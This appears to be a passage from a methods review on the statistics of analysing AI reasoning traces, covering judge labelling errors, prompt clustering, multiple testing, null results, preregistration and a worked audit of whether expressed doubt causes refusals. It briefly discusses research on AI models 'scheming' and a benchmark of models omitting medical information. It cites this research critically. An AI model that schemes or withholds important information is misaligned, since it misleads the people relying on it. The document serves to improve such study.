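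The judge still needs to see the agent's actions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared records of agents' work with faulty versions that had the same final reply. A judge that saw only the reply could not tell them apart, while one that saw and checked every step distinguished all of them. The second judge's score for separating them fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when it still saw every step but was instructed to judge the reply. Researchers who hide the trace should therefore keep the judge's instructions the same, or they will not know whether a different result came from hiding the trace or from changing the instructions.

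The harm that labelling errors do depends on whether they are equally common with and without the feature. Let the judge's sensitivity be the share of real refusals it labels as refusals, and its specificity the share of other answers it labels correctly. If both are the same in the two groups, then

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

With 90% for each, a true difference of 20 percentage points is measured as 16. The error shrinks the measured effect but does not create one.

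Suppose doubt in the trace has no effect, and the model refuses 20% of the time with or without it. The judge sees the trace and mislabels 10% of the compliant answers as refusals when the trace expresses doubt. The measured refusal rate is then 28% with doubt and 20% without. More rollouts would only make this false 8-point difference look more certain.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction. According to EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, errors in recording an exposure that are unrelated to the outcome usually pull the estimate towards zero. *Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) shows one kind of exception. When an analysis also includes a confounder, random error in the exposure or the confounder can make an effect look larger. For example, if a study measures problem difficulty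 badly, adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding.

Even a judge with high overall accuracy can bias the estimated effect if its error rate differs between rollouts with and without the feature. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the bias can depend on which language model did the labelling. A study of traces should therefore report the judge's accuracy separately for rollouts with and without the feature.

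*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models' labelling errors change a study's conclusion. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, usually by missing a real difference. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result.

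Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but missed many more real effects. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some judgements about ideology. Labelling a trace feature such as "expresses doubt" carries this risk, which a search for the word "wait" largely avoids.

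### Prompts, not rollouts

If a claim concerns one prefix, each rollout is an independent observation. If it concerns a type of prompt, rollouts of the same prompt partly repeat one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. With m rollouts per prompt and a correlation ρ between rollouts of the same prompt, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

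Twenty prompts with 100 rollouts each give 2,000 rollouts. If the intraclass correlation ρ between rollouts of the same prompt is 0.3, they estimate an average rate about as precisely as 65 independent rollouts would.

The paper's example is a result for Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more if they ignore this kind of clustering, where several responses come from the same prompt.

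An experiment that runs both conditions on every prompt cancels the differences in baseline between prompts. What remains is variation in the effect itself. Let K be the number of prompts, n the rollouts per condition on each prompt, r the rate of the behaviour, and τ the standard deviation of the true effect across prompts. For a small effect, the standard error of the average is roughly

√( (τ² + 2r(1 − r)/n) / K ).

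Sampling more rollouts per prompt reduces the sampling noise within prompts, but not the error from the effect varying across prompts. Suppose the behaviour occurs in about 20% of rollouts in each condition, and the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across prompts. With 1,000 rollouts per condition, the estimated effect has a standard error of 2.9 points if the rollouts come from 20 prompts with 50 each, and 1.9 points if they come from 200 prompts with 5 each.

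A researcher can calculate the difference for each prompt and then average over prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for most of its statistics, which reduces one set of 195 rows to 75 prompts. A researcher can also use a bootstrap that draws whole prompts at random, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with clusters.

Both approaches need enough prompts. *GYROval* (2026) cites a threshold of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

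### Many phrases and several models

Testing many phrases produces false positives, as does testing every sentence in a trace. With 50 independent tests of phrases that have no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 92%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show a response to pictures of people. The paper reports a similar result for a network with random weights, given 300 film-review sentences. Without a correction for the number of tests, some of the network's activations appeared to correlate with whether a sentence was positive.

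Holm's method limits the chance of getting any false positives. With 50 phrases, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows more findings and limits the expected share that are false. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison it runs, so nobody can correct for only the comparisons they choose to report.

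*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the effect. For traces, a researcher could shuffle the "contains the phrase" labels among each prompt's rollouts and repeat the analysis. If the shuffled data yield about as many important phrases as the real data, the original findings are weak evidence of an effect.

Researchers should also show results for each model, because an average over models can hide opposite effects. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) observes that a prompt tuned to produce a desired result in one model often fails to produce it in another. Agreement across models is therefore a useful but incomplete check, since all of them may share a confounder.

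Pooling other groups can mislead in the same way. When Jia and Mu first steered Gemma's activations, steering hardly changed the error rate either in cases where the model almost always made the error or in cases where it almost never did. The overall error rate still seemed to rise from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%, because the figures mixed the two groups in different proportions.

### Reporting a null result

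A p-value above 0.05 does not show whether an effect is negligible or just badly measured. For example, a difference of 1 percentage point with a 95% interval from −1 to 3 has a p-value of about 0.33, and so does a difference of 10 points with an interval from −10 to 30. The first result is good evidence that any effect is small, but the second is compatible with a very large one.

To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers should state in advance the smallest effect that would matter and show that the whole interval around their estimate lies below it. They also need to show that the experiment could have found an effect. For example, a study that bans "wait" should show that the ban made the model check its work less, and a study that edits traces should show that it used control edits and passed Garcia's three checks.

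### Published guidance and its disputes

Most official guidance so far concerns benchmark scores. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which uses mixed-effects models to separate sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a separate draft until 31 March 2026. Both are useful for the statistics of a trace study, but neither sets a standard for deciding whether a phrase in the trace caused an answer.

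Joshi and colleagues come closer with a seven-item checklist. It asks researchers to state:

- the exact quantity they measured
- the rung of the ladder that their method reaches
- the rung that their claim needs
- whether the method reaches at least as high as the claim
- the alternatives they have not ruled out
- what they varied to test robustness
- the models and tasks to which the claim applies

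A review of 186 claims from 50 papers on models' internals found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That estimate varies with who labels the claims and how. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 53.5% of the claims in a session with human oversight and 41.9% with a fixed prompt, and seven language models ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The meanings of the verbs are also unsettled. The labelling guide puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association.

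Researchers disagree about how much proof a claim needs. Nanda and colleagues argue for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose test tasks that represent their real goal and judge a method by its success on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports few conclusions about other conditions unless the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between the two, accepting that an explanation is a model to be judged by its usefulness but calling for uncertainty estimates and comparisons with explicit alternatives.

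The pragmatic standard seems sufficient for using a trace feature as a monitor, but not for claiming that the feature explains why the model acted, because a feature that is only a symptom of the actual cause can pass the same tests.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" by comparing it with the search for language in apes. It objects to striking quotations picked from reasoning logs, studies without hypotheses or control conditions, and words such as "knows" where the data show only that a model can tell two kinds of text apart. Some of the researchers it discusses present their cases as existence proofs. One verified case can show that a behaviour is possible, but showing what drives it requires a comparison.

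Preregistration, or publicly filing hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, is also contested. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI conferences and journals should require it, which they currently do not. One objection is that AI experiments are so cheap that researchers could run many and register the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) responds with a template in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. It adds that researchers can register an estimate or a prediction as well as a significance test, and can still report unexpected findings if they label them as such.

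*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a stricter test, confirming the result on a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can tune a prompt on it beforehand. But a failure to replicate would be ambiguous, since the original effect may have been real and the new model may simply differ.

A public plan helps readers check whether a study's departures from it affect the results. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, registered an analysis of per-scenario averages that excluded empty outputs. It instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a harm score of 4. Its table of departures from the plan reports that under the registered rule, five of the six models meet the criterion and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

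Garcia also describes three main tests as specified in advance, but the paper lists them differently in two places. The effect of where the answer appears is a main test in one list and only diagnostic in the other. A dated public plan would show which list came first.

### Auditing "doubt makes the model refuse"

Suppose a team reports that doubt in a model's reasoning trace makes it refuse requests. The team should first define doubt. "I'm not sure this formula is right" expresses doubt about the content, but "I'm not sure I should help with this" is already partly a refusal. If the label covers both, part of the result follows from the definition. The team should publish the instructions given to the judge that labels doubt, check a sample of its labels against human labels, and repeat the analysis with a narrower definition. The judge that labels refusals should see only the answer, not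 the reasoning trace.

Across all prompts, the model refuses in 40% of rollouts that express doubt and 15% of those that don't. The team can report that expressions of doubt predict refusal across these prompts. That might be enough for a monitor, but it doesn't show that doubt causes refusal, because harmful requests could produce both.

Within prompts, the model refuses in 24% of rollouts that express doubt and 19% of those that don't, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5. The team can write that "on the same prompt, the model refused 5 percentage points more often in rollouts that expressed doubt," and should add a confidence interval clustered by prompt. It still shouldn't write that expressing doubt "makes" the model refuse, because an earlier remark in the trace that the request looks dangerous could lead to both the doubt and the refusal.

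The team then resamples from fixed prefixes, with 2,000 rollouts in each arm. The model refuses 21% of the time when the next sentence expresses doubt and 19% when it does not, a difference of 2 points with an interval from −0.5 to 4.5. The team may write that "at these points in these traces, we found no clear effect of expressing doubt on refusal, and an increase of more than about 4.5 points is unlikely," but not that doubt has no effect.

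It also can't conclude that earlier text explains the drop from 5 points to 2, because the interval around 2 nearly reaches 5 and the earlier estimate is also uncertain. The two comparisons also measure different things, since the within-prompt figure covers doubt anywhere in the trace, perhaps several times, while resampling tests one sentence. If the model often expresses doubt later in the comparison arm, the 2-point estimate will understate the effect of removing doubt altogether.

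The margin of 2.5 points assumes that the rollouts are independent, which is right for these particular prefixes. A claim about new prompts needs a wider margin if the effect varies between prompts. If the rollouts come from 50 prompts, with one prefix each, and the true effect has a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts, the margin grows to about 3.3 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3. If the team had decided in advance that only an effect of 5 points or more would matter, it could rule out an effect that large for the traces it tested, but not for prompts of this type in general.

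Reducing the margin to 1 point for the same prefixes would take about 12,300 rollouts per arm. Even unlimited rollouts of these 50 prompts would leave a margin of about 2.2 points for prompts in general, so the team would need more prompts to reach 1 point.
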